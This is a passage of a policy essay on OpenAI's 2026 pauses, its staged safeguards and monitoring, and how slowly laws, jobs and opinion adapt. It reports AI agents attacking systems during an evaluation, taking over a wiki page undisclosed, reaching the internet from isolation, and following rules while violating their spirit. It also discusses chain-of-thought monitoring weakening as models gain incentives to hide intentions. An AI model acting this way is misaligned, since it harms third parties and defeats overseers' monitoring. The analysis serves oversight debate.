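Astra's release is better evidence of how OpenAI weighs speed against adaptation. Kahn noted that it was the first model the company had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it 27 days after imposing the extra limits. In April, Altman had written in *Our principles* (2026) that society needs to understand and integrate each new level of AI ability, which "requires time". People outside OpenAI had about four weeks between the first public warning about Astra's abilities and its release, which might be long enough for a security team to fix its most urgent weaknesses but is too short for most governments to change a law.

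OpenAI reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for vetted users, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and a life sciences model called Rosalind. This part of its conduct fits gradual release best, because the people who protect computer systems can prepare while most attackers have a weaker tool.

### Where the computing power went

In the week after 7 August, OpenAI's allocation of computing power to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose 17.2%, and OpenAI calculated that this increase offset about 85% of the drop.

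By these percentages, the limits cut Astra's training by more than half but reduced the total computing power OpenAI was using for this kind of work by little more than 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the limits, they lost 59.2 units and other models gained about 50.3. Since that gain was a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with about 293 units, so the total fell from about 393 to 384.

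The finding covers one week and one set of reinforcement learning workloads. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so their use of other models might have risen anyway. OpenAI called the pattern "consistent with substitution" and cited anecdotal reports that researchers had found other uses for the chips. Substitution is plausible because chips are expensive and researchers usually have more experiments waiting than they can run.

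The time such a restriction gains depends on how useful the other work is for building the next frontier model. The table applies the August percentages to four weeks of restrictions and shows the loss in days of Astra-class work at the earlier rate.

| Value of the replacement work, compared with work on Astra | Work lost in four weeks |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 days |
| Half | 9.5 days |
| None | 16.6 days |

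OpenAI did not specify what the replacement work was. If researchers used the chips to study alignment on smaller models, the restriction did more good than a complete halt would have, because safety research advanced while Astra was on hold. If they tested training methods for Astra's successor, the company gained very little time. OpenAI did write that it was moving safety and alignment workloads to its new, more secure environments first.

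To gain time, a pause would therefore have to cover every model above a certain level of ability or specify how a company may use the freed chips. OpenAI came close to saying this when it wrote that discussions of pace should extend to how computing power under new controls "can best be used". The data are also relevant to the fear that a pause builds up a compute overhang. Restricting one model leaves few chips idle, but researchers can move the reassigned chips back as soon as the restriction ends.

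Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. With a fixed supply of chips, that reduces the amount of such work the company can do by about 17%. The reduction lasts as long as the rule does, even if OpenAI switches from Astra to another strong model.

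Substitution between companies could matter more than substitution within one. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's figures can't show which matters more, but they do show that even a company that controls all its own chips found it hard to turn a restriction on one model into a general slowdown.

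### The rules of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, describes what changes at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
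|---|---|---|
| Research | In a closed environment, with training cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | With access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With people and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

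OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It treats letting staff use a model for ordinary work as a large change in risk, because it then depends much more on the model behaving well. Outside groups also test its most capable models before public release.

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but staff can take much longer to give that order. On 20 September, monitoring flagged the research model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. Rules announced in August required staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that rule covered the September alert, they took about two hours too long. OpenAI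 now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

The people who set OpenAI's target dates also have a large say in whether a model moves forward. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but under the 2025 Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations. An outside body with the power to block a model would be a stronger check when a review could make OpenAI miss a published deadline.

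On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. It resumed training on 1 October.

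The November rules set no minimum time between stages, and their safeguards cover the model and OpenAI's systems, not how ready the public is. A model that passes its reviews quickly could go from research to public release before anyone outside OpenAI has adjusted to the previous one. The rules should make an accident less likely, but they do little to slow safe releases that come faster than people can adapt.

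A model can also do valuable work before its first review, because OpenAI's staff may use research models inside the closed environment. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents that it combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. An automated AI researcher could in principle start work the same way, before OpenAI approved it for ordinary staff use.

### A researcher the public cannot use

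Teachers who use a new model learn which assignments no longer test a student, and companies learn which jobs still need a person. An automated AI researcher could work inside OpenAI for months or years without giving people outside the company that experience, although its research would speed up the development of models that eventually reach the public.

OpenAI's internal models are already visibly ahead of its public ones. On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported. 日本時事新聞 wrote that the model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so Hugging Face had to deal with a system it had never been able to try.

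Faster AI progress would widen this gap even if the delay before each release stayed the same. Suppose the public always gets a model three months after OpenAI's staff. At METR's doubling time of 129 days for the length of tasks models can handle, the staff's model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the public's. If automated research halved the doubling time, that ratio would rise to about 2.6.

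OpenAI has published data as a partial substitute for experience. Its September and November posts gave lawmakers a much better idea of how quickly researchers were adopting agents. The substitution data are especially useful because they make it harder to claim that pausing a single model gains much time. But knowing that agents can do more of an engineer's work doesn't teach people how to work with them or show how they fail in a hospital or a school.

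OpenAI also decides what to publish and when. In early September, Kahn reported, evidence emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI has since described a policy that lets any employee propose an incident for publication, with its Safety Advisory Group settling disagreements about whether to publish. The policy should bring more cases to light, though OpenAI still makes the final decision.

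OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside groups for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site within an agreed scope, evaluating OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

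Delays matter more when progress is fast. A three-month wait is tolerable for a report on a model that will be used for years, but a report on an automated researcher could describe a system that OpenAI has already replaced. Redactions are also a problem, as they were in METR's work at Anthropic.

The assessors can tell developers most of what they would have learned from a public release, because skilled outsiders can find faults that OpenAI's staff missed. They are a poor replacement for society's experience of a system, because four organisations can warn governments about it but can't retrain workers or help a profession find uses for it. They would be more useful for planning if OpenAI also asked them to measure how far it had automated its research and let them publish the result on a fixed schedule.

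### Pachocki's case for slowing down

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki explained why he expects AI to start driving its own progress and why that worries him. His concern began in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent a night in the office then, thinking more about how to alert people that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes than about products.

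Pachocki bases his forecast mainly on computing power. Around 2017, after several projects had improved steadily with scale, OpenAI concluded that more computing power would keep making AI more intelligent. Pachocki regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way, usually by researchers with access to many chips. Automated research extends this process by letting a company turn computing power directly into more research. The AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. For this to work, AI only has to match people at enough of the relevant tasks, not at everything.

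Pachocki based his "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI) on internal results that outsiders cannot examine. He called growing automation "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress", but he also described choices that bring it closer. For example, OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a lower priority because it considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. Pachocki wrote that focusing on RSI was the only way to stay at the frontier. The pursuit of RSI is therefore partly a result of competition, which governments or an agreement between companies could change.

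Pachocki does not think the field should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. He wrote that people grow AI systems more than they design them. A company repeats a simple training step an enormous number of times and then studies the result, much as a neuroscientist studies a brain. Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and their results become harder to interpret as models improve.

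The July incident gave him an example of how alignment training can fail. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. A model can therefore learn one rule well without understanding the wider principle.

Better monitoring could compensate for imperfect alignment, but OpenAI's main method, chain-of-thought monitoring, is getting weaker. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. It hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users to protect it from that kind of pressure. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning is getting harder to keep separate from supervised text.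 Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that inspect the model's internals directly, but he still expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

This is why he believes that no laboratory can responsibly continue scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He proposed several responses:

- Companies should direct their increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and build up safety cases for more capable systems.
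- Voluntary rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should become widely mandated safety standards, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.
- Until such standards exist, voluntary slowdowns should become common, and OpenAI will hold back its own scaling when necessary.
- Governments should make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

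The proposals lack dates and thresholds. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not define "much longer" or specify what evidence would make the company slow down, although it had set a target month for its automated researcher. He was also "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, even though OpenAI's policy of gradual release is supposed to prepare people.

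OpenAI's political conduct may not match Pachocki's proposals either. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat plans for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The second pause, two weeks after the essay, is better evidence that OpenAI will slow down by itself, but it followed an incident, and Pachocki was arguing for restraint before one happens.

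### The charge of circularity

Kahn accused Pachocki of a circular argument. Pachocki had written that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need for defensive systems. Kahn summarised this as "the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is building more powerful AI", and found it hard to reconcile with the call for a slowdown.

The defences Pachocki had in mind in his essay were against "the dangers posed by other AI", including systems that OpenAI does not control. If rivals and criminals will have stronger AI next year, a company that stops today does not remove the danger, and defenders may need better tools. If everyone slows down, the need for new defences grows more slowly too. He can therefore consistently argue for building defences while others keep racing and for seeking an agreement under which nobody has to race.

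This answers the charge of circularity, but every laboratory can use the same reasoning, and each new defensive model gives the others another reason to continue. Building the defence can also create the danger, as it did in July, when the attack came from OpenAI's own models while the company was evaluating their cybersecurity abilities.

Pachocki wrote that there was a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Defenders can do much of that work with existing models. This defensive argument supports giving them early access, as Daybreak does, more strongly than it supports OpenAI's goal of automating AI research by a particular month, because an automated researcher would also speed up the development of attackers' future tools.

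Pachocki warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Whether the Charter's promise still stands

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and to help it instead, which could also slow the race. OpenAI made the pledge in response to the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which is close to what Pachocki described in 2026.

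The Charter clause appears to remain formally in force. It was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, with its example of a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But Altman left it out of the new principles he published on 26 April, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work, meaning the new ones. Altman had promised to be transparent about how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain in his post whether the new principles replace the Charter's promise or apply alongside it.

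The new principles contain a milder alternative. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Those problems can be societal as well as technical, so this wording fits gradual adaptation better than the Charter does. However, it states only an expectation, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing.

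OpenAI's March 2028 target does not by itself trigger the Charter clause, because the clause concerns a rival that is ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI could also meet the target without building AGI. A system could automate AI research but do poorly at nursing or negotiation, while the Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The target nevertheless makes the clause more relevant. In December 2026, March 2028 is 15 months away, well within the Charter's two years. Suppose OpenAI thought a careful rival had a 60% chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028, and that such a system would have a 50% chance of leading to AGI by December 2028. The rival's chance of reaching AGI within two years by this route would be 30%, too low to trigger the clause. If the estimates were 80% and 65%, the chance would be 52%, just high enough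 to trigger it.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate because Claude already leads so much of its research. OpenAI could still argue that Anthropic is not ahead or not careful enough. To support the second argument, it could cite Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", Axios reported.

The Charter never requires a company to step aside if it believes it will reach AGI first, however dangerous the race becomes. OpenAI promoted Astra as a "generational leap" towards AGI, so its leaders probably do not believe that a rival is about to reach it first. The clause was written for a case where one careful project pulls ahead, and it gives little guidance when several companies are close together and none has solved alignment.

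## How fast laws, work and public opinion have adapted

In its October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, 29 months away. When it declared the research intern finished, 18 of those months were left, and its pauses in 2026 did not change the March 2028 target. Governments have needed much longer than that to write broad AI laws and bring them into force, though they have sometimes acted within days using existing powers.

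### Legal and research calendars

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI, which includes systems for screening job applicants and marking exams, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These dates fall about four months before and after the end of March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher.

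Even the earlier date, December 2027, comes more than six and a half years after the proposal. The postponement from August 2026 adds 16 months, over half the time OpenAI allowed between announcing its AI researcher and finishing it. The delay has little direct effect on the automated researcher, because the high-risk duties mostly concern AI that makes decisions about the public, not experiments inside a laboratory. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

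In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes one of them, the SAFE AI Act, as a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, they would begin on 1 July 2028, three months after OpenAI's deadline of the end of March 2028.

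The proposals in Congress have also kept changing. In June, a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their bill was the most likely to pass in 2026, but senators disagreed about how far it should go, and Gold expected difficult negotiations (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety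 framework*, 2026). By December, all three leading proposals would have left stronger state laws in place.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces its intern and researcher targets |
| June 2026 | US executive order calls for voluntary testing of top models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares the intern finished |
| January 2027 | A new US Congress takes office |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties begin for some high-risk AI |
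| **March 2028** | **OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher** |
| 1 July 2028 | Most SAFE AI Act measures begin, if it becomes law on 1 January 2027 |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties begin for the remaining high-risk AI |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election |

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects AI to be "*the* issue in 2028". If OpenAI meets its target, automated AI research will begin seven months before Americans elect the president who has to deal with it.

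### What governments did quickly

The White House moved much faster than Congress. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the order to one day before OpenAI's policy blueprint of 2 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice.

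The government went from a voluntary scheme to taking two models off the market in eleven days. It could do this because the Commerce Department already had authority over exports and did not need a vote in Congress.

The public learned little about the rules. In July, the government was testing models although it had not finished the framework, which it hoped to complete by early August (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Acting this quickly can stop a dangerous release, but hospitals and state regulators cannot prepare for rules they cannot read. The June action also concerned models that Anthropic had released. OpenAI might keep an automated researcher internal, in which case a check tied to release would never apply to it.

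The EU's Digital Omnibus also includes a measure that took effect quickly, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had started to apply, about four months after the amendment came into force. Complying with a ban on one type of product takes far less preparation than meeting the high-risk duties, which require companies in many industries to document and monitor their systems.

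California, New York and Illinois have also moved faster than Congress, passing laws on frontier AI safety. Lehane wrote that California had built the core disclosure rules, New York had adopted a similar approach and Illinois had added independent checks of what companies disclose. The country will therefore have some rules to build on in 2028, whatever Congress does.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

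Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs, partly because they measure different things:

- **United States.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three Stanford researchers, compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI with their peers. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower, they found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026).
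- **France.** The Banque de France looked at hiring as well as the total number of people in work. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), it found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

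The American figure measures the gap between two groups, not the number of jobs that disappeared. The gap would be 19% if employment in the exposed group fell by 19% while their peers' stayed level. It would be almost the same if employment in the exposed group fell by only 3% while their peers' rose by 20%, since 97 is about 19% below 120. In the second case, young people in exposed jobs would have missed out on their peers' gains, but their employment would not have collapsed.

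The French results are easier to reconcile than they look, because hiring changes much faster than headcount. Suppose 100 people leave and 100 join an occupation of 1,000 workers each year. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, 80 people join, and after a year the occupation has 980 workers. A statistician could easily miss that 2% fall in headcount, even though a fifth of the applicants who would have found a job did not.

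Canada's results are the best reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in youth hiring. Hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so there must be another cause, such as a weak economy. That cause could also explain some of the decline in exposed jobs elsewhere, though this does not rule out a smaller, additional effect from AI.

Together, the studies suggest that if AI is changing employment, it is doing so mainly by reducing entry-level hiring. Employers can adapt this way without dismissing anyone or suddenly reorganising teams. The people affected do not yet have jobs and often chose their training years earlier. A student who began a three-year degree in September 2025, a month before OpenAI's livestream, will graduate a few months after OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher. Universities can change what they teach before then, but any changes will come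 too late for that student's first year.

All three studies also describe the effects of AI up to 2026, when OpenAI's agents failed to complete most of the longer research tasks without help. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how a much more capable system would affect employment.

### Public opinion about the pace

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Such agreement between the parties is unusual in American politics, which makes the result important for lawmakers.

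Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that opinion leaned negative in each, which makes it less likely that the result depends on how one poll worded its question. One of the five, a Quinnipiac poll from September, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion varies more elsewhere. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

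OpenAI could count this as a partial success for gradual release, because people have evidently noticed the technology. But four years after ChatGPT's release, nearly two-thirds of Americans say the pace is too fast. They may be wrong, and a person can dislike the speed of a change while coping with it well. The poll measures how people feel about the pace, not whether they have learned new skills or made plans.

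Concern also takes time to become policy. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen wrote that AI companies would face harsher treatment from Washington, and that OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals since August to prepare for it. The new Congress will take office about 15 months before the end of March 2028.

### Normal technology or something faster

In November 2025, OpenAI described two schools of thought about how society will respond to AI. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet. It spreads in ways that give people a chance to adapt, and the usual tools of public policy should work. OpenAI thought this described AI at about its level at the time, so most developers should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and certainly not a different set of rules in each of the 50 states.

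In the other scenario, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. OpenAI reasoned that if society cannot adapt in the normal way, ordinary regulation will not be able to do much either. Companies would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI wanted public institutions to hold developers to account in both scenarios, but thought the way to do this "might have to differ from the past".

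The distinction is useful, but OpenAI gave no test for telling which situation the world is in. This is a serious gap because the two situations require different preparations, and the second could begin while daily life still seems to fit the first. The problem is urgent because OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress within a few years. That makes March 2028 a plausible date for the change from the first situation to the second. By OpenAI's own reasoning, governments should not rely on ordinary regulation after that. They would need emergency arrangements between countries, negotiated beforehand.

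In the same post, OpenAI predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, because "the way we live has a lot of inertia even with much better tools". The forecast has held up well so far. In the year after the post, AI went far beyond the very small discoveries OpenAI had expected for 2026, but most people's daily lives changed little.

This kind of constancy could mean that people have changed their rules, skills or plans so that life can go on (adaptation), or that they have not changed them yet (inertia). The two look alike from the outside. A school that has redesigned its exams so that students still have to think may seem as normal from day to day as a school that has not yet noticed its students using AI.

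OpenAI's wording suggests inertia, and elsewhere in the post it describes the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense". That gap grows when capabilities improve and habits stay the same. If METR's trend continued from October 2025 to March 2028, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than a hundredfold. Gradual release is supposed to prevent sudden jumps, but people who changed nothing in that time would still face one at work when an employer or competitor began to use the new systems.

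Inertia still has some value because it spares people from reorganising their lives around tools that may soon be obsolete, and French workers who already had jobs seem to have benefited from it. But it only gives societies time to adapt, and somebody has to use that time. Altman and Pachocki made a similar point in June 2026, arguing that cars became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. However, the US government first required seat belts in new cars only in 1968, 60 years after Ford introduced the Model T.

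### What OpenAI asks governments to do

OpenAI set out its main safety proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint of 2 June. It wants Congress to turn the common features of the three state laws into a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers of the most capable models would have to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for an independent audit each year. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

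The blueprint would also build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, in stages:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models must go through its evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI certifies outside assessors, who regularly examine progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), powerful models in internal use and the safeguards around them.

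CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it failed to finish an evaluation by a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security + Technology, which published Khan's review of the blueprint, contrasted this with a framework that Anthropic released eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. (The institute later received one of OpenAI's research grants.)

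OpenAI has a reason for starting slowly, since a new agency that tries to do too much may do all of it badly. But under its plan, the public bears the risk of delay. A shortage of evaluators is most likely when models are improving fastest, and the deadline would then allow untested models to be released.

OpenAI's tone became more urgent over the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, Lehane asked for mandatory national rules and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns". He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The same month, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI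 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Less than a year after warning about a patchwork of state laws, the company was supporting additions to it until Congress acted.

The economic proposals came earlier and are less developed. OpenAI published a 13-page paper on industrial policy on 6 April, and its page for the paper explains that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. The ideas include:

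- **A public wealth fund.** AI companies would provide the first money, and citizens would receive dividends whether or not they owned shares, as Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* explains. The Decoder quoted the paper's warning that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".
- **Automatic safety nets.** Economic "tripwires" would expand support for workers without waiting for a new law. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* also describes a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and company profits.
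- **Changes to work.** Employers would test a 32-hour week at full pay, and benefits such as health care and pensions would follow people from job to job.
- **Preparation for emergencies.** Governments would write containment playbooks for AI that escapes control, which The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists among the paper's main proposals.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested developing the electricity grid faster, which would also help the company's own data centres.

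Reactions to OpenAI's paper were divided. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found it more visionary than anything governments had produced, but warned readers to be wary of the company's self-interest. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), critics said the ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) noted that the paper appeared while OpenAI faced rising competition and pressure from an approaching stock market listing.

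Those pressures are a good reason to watch what OpenAI does when a bill comes to a vote. The charge of nihilism fits the company better in April than in September, when it was asking for binding rules on itself. OpenAI has still been less specific about its April ideas than about safety. Its June policy agenda names the state laws and the federal body it wants to build a safety framework on. The agenda also commits the company to working with policymakers to "develop and implement" a plan for the economic transition, but only lists ideas the plan might include, such as portable benefits, wealth funds and adaptive safety nets.

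### Whether the proposals could be in place by March 2028

The safety rules have a reasonable chance, because three states have already tested versions of them and companies follow many of the practices voluntarily. Mandatory evaluation by CAISI is harder. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and CAISI needed a year to hire staff and obtain secure computers, the first mandatory tests would take place in mid-2028. For tests to take place by the end of March 2028, Congress would have to act by the end of March 2027.

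| Proposal | What has to happen first | In place by March 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, published safety frameworks and audits | A federal law, or more state laws | Partly in place in three states; likely to spread |
| Compulsory CAISI evaluation before release | A law, funding and hiring | Only if Congress acts by early 2027 |
| Regular assessments of progress towards RSI | Agreed measurements and certified assessors | Perhaps in an early form |
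| Trials of a 32-hour week | Willing employers | Yes, on a small scale |
| Automatic safety nets | Agreed triggers, funding and a law | Unlikely |
| Public wealth fund | A law and a large amount of money | Possible on paper, too early for useful dividends |

The regular assessments matter more for the automated researcher than the tests before release, because the assessments would cover internal use. But OpenAI wrote that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and someone has to develop these before assessors can use them.

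The economic measures are further behind. On 17 August, OpenAI announced grants to 14 organisations to study its April proposals (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The projects last six months and will report in 2027. The Tax Foundation will write a paper on how AI could change government revenue, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. These ideas are worth studying, but a government that waited for the results would have about a year to write and pass a law and build the system to run it before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

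Automatic support also needs a trigger, and the studies of young workers show how hard it would be to choose one. A trigger based on the employment gap that the Stanford researchers measured might already have gone off, while one based on total headcount in France would not have. In Canada, officials would have had to decide whether AI was responsible. A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will use its grant to link signs of disruption to possible policies. It may well find a better measure, but politicians would still have to agree on how much disruption should start the support.

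A wealth fund could start quickly but still pay people little for years. If AI companies and the government put in $1 trillion and the fund paid out 4% annually, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $118 a year. A worker who lost a job in 2028 would immediately need far more than that.

The remaining option is to give society more time to adapt. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, measured partly by perplexity. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the company would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits". Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thought the proposal was a fancy "way of saying there are no limits", because it lets development continue as long as safeguards keep up. A limit could also depend on whether society is ready, for example by barring a company from training its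 next model until CAISI is able to test the latest one. OpenAI's blueprint instead lets developers go ahead when the government's evaluators fall behind.
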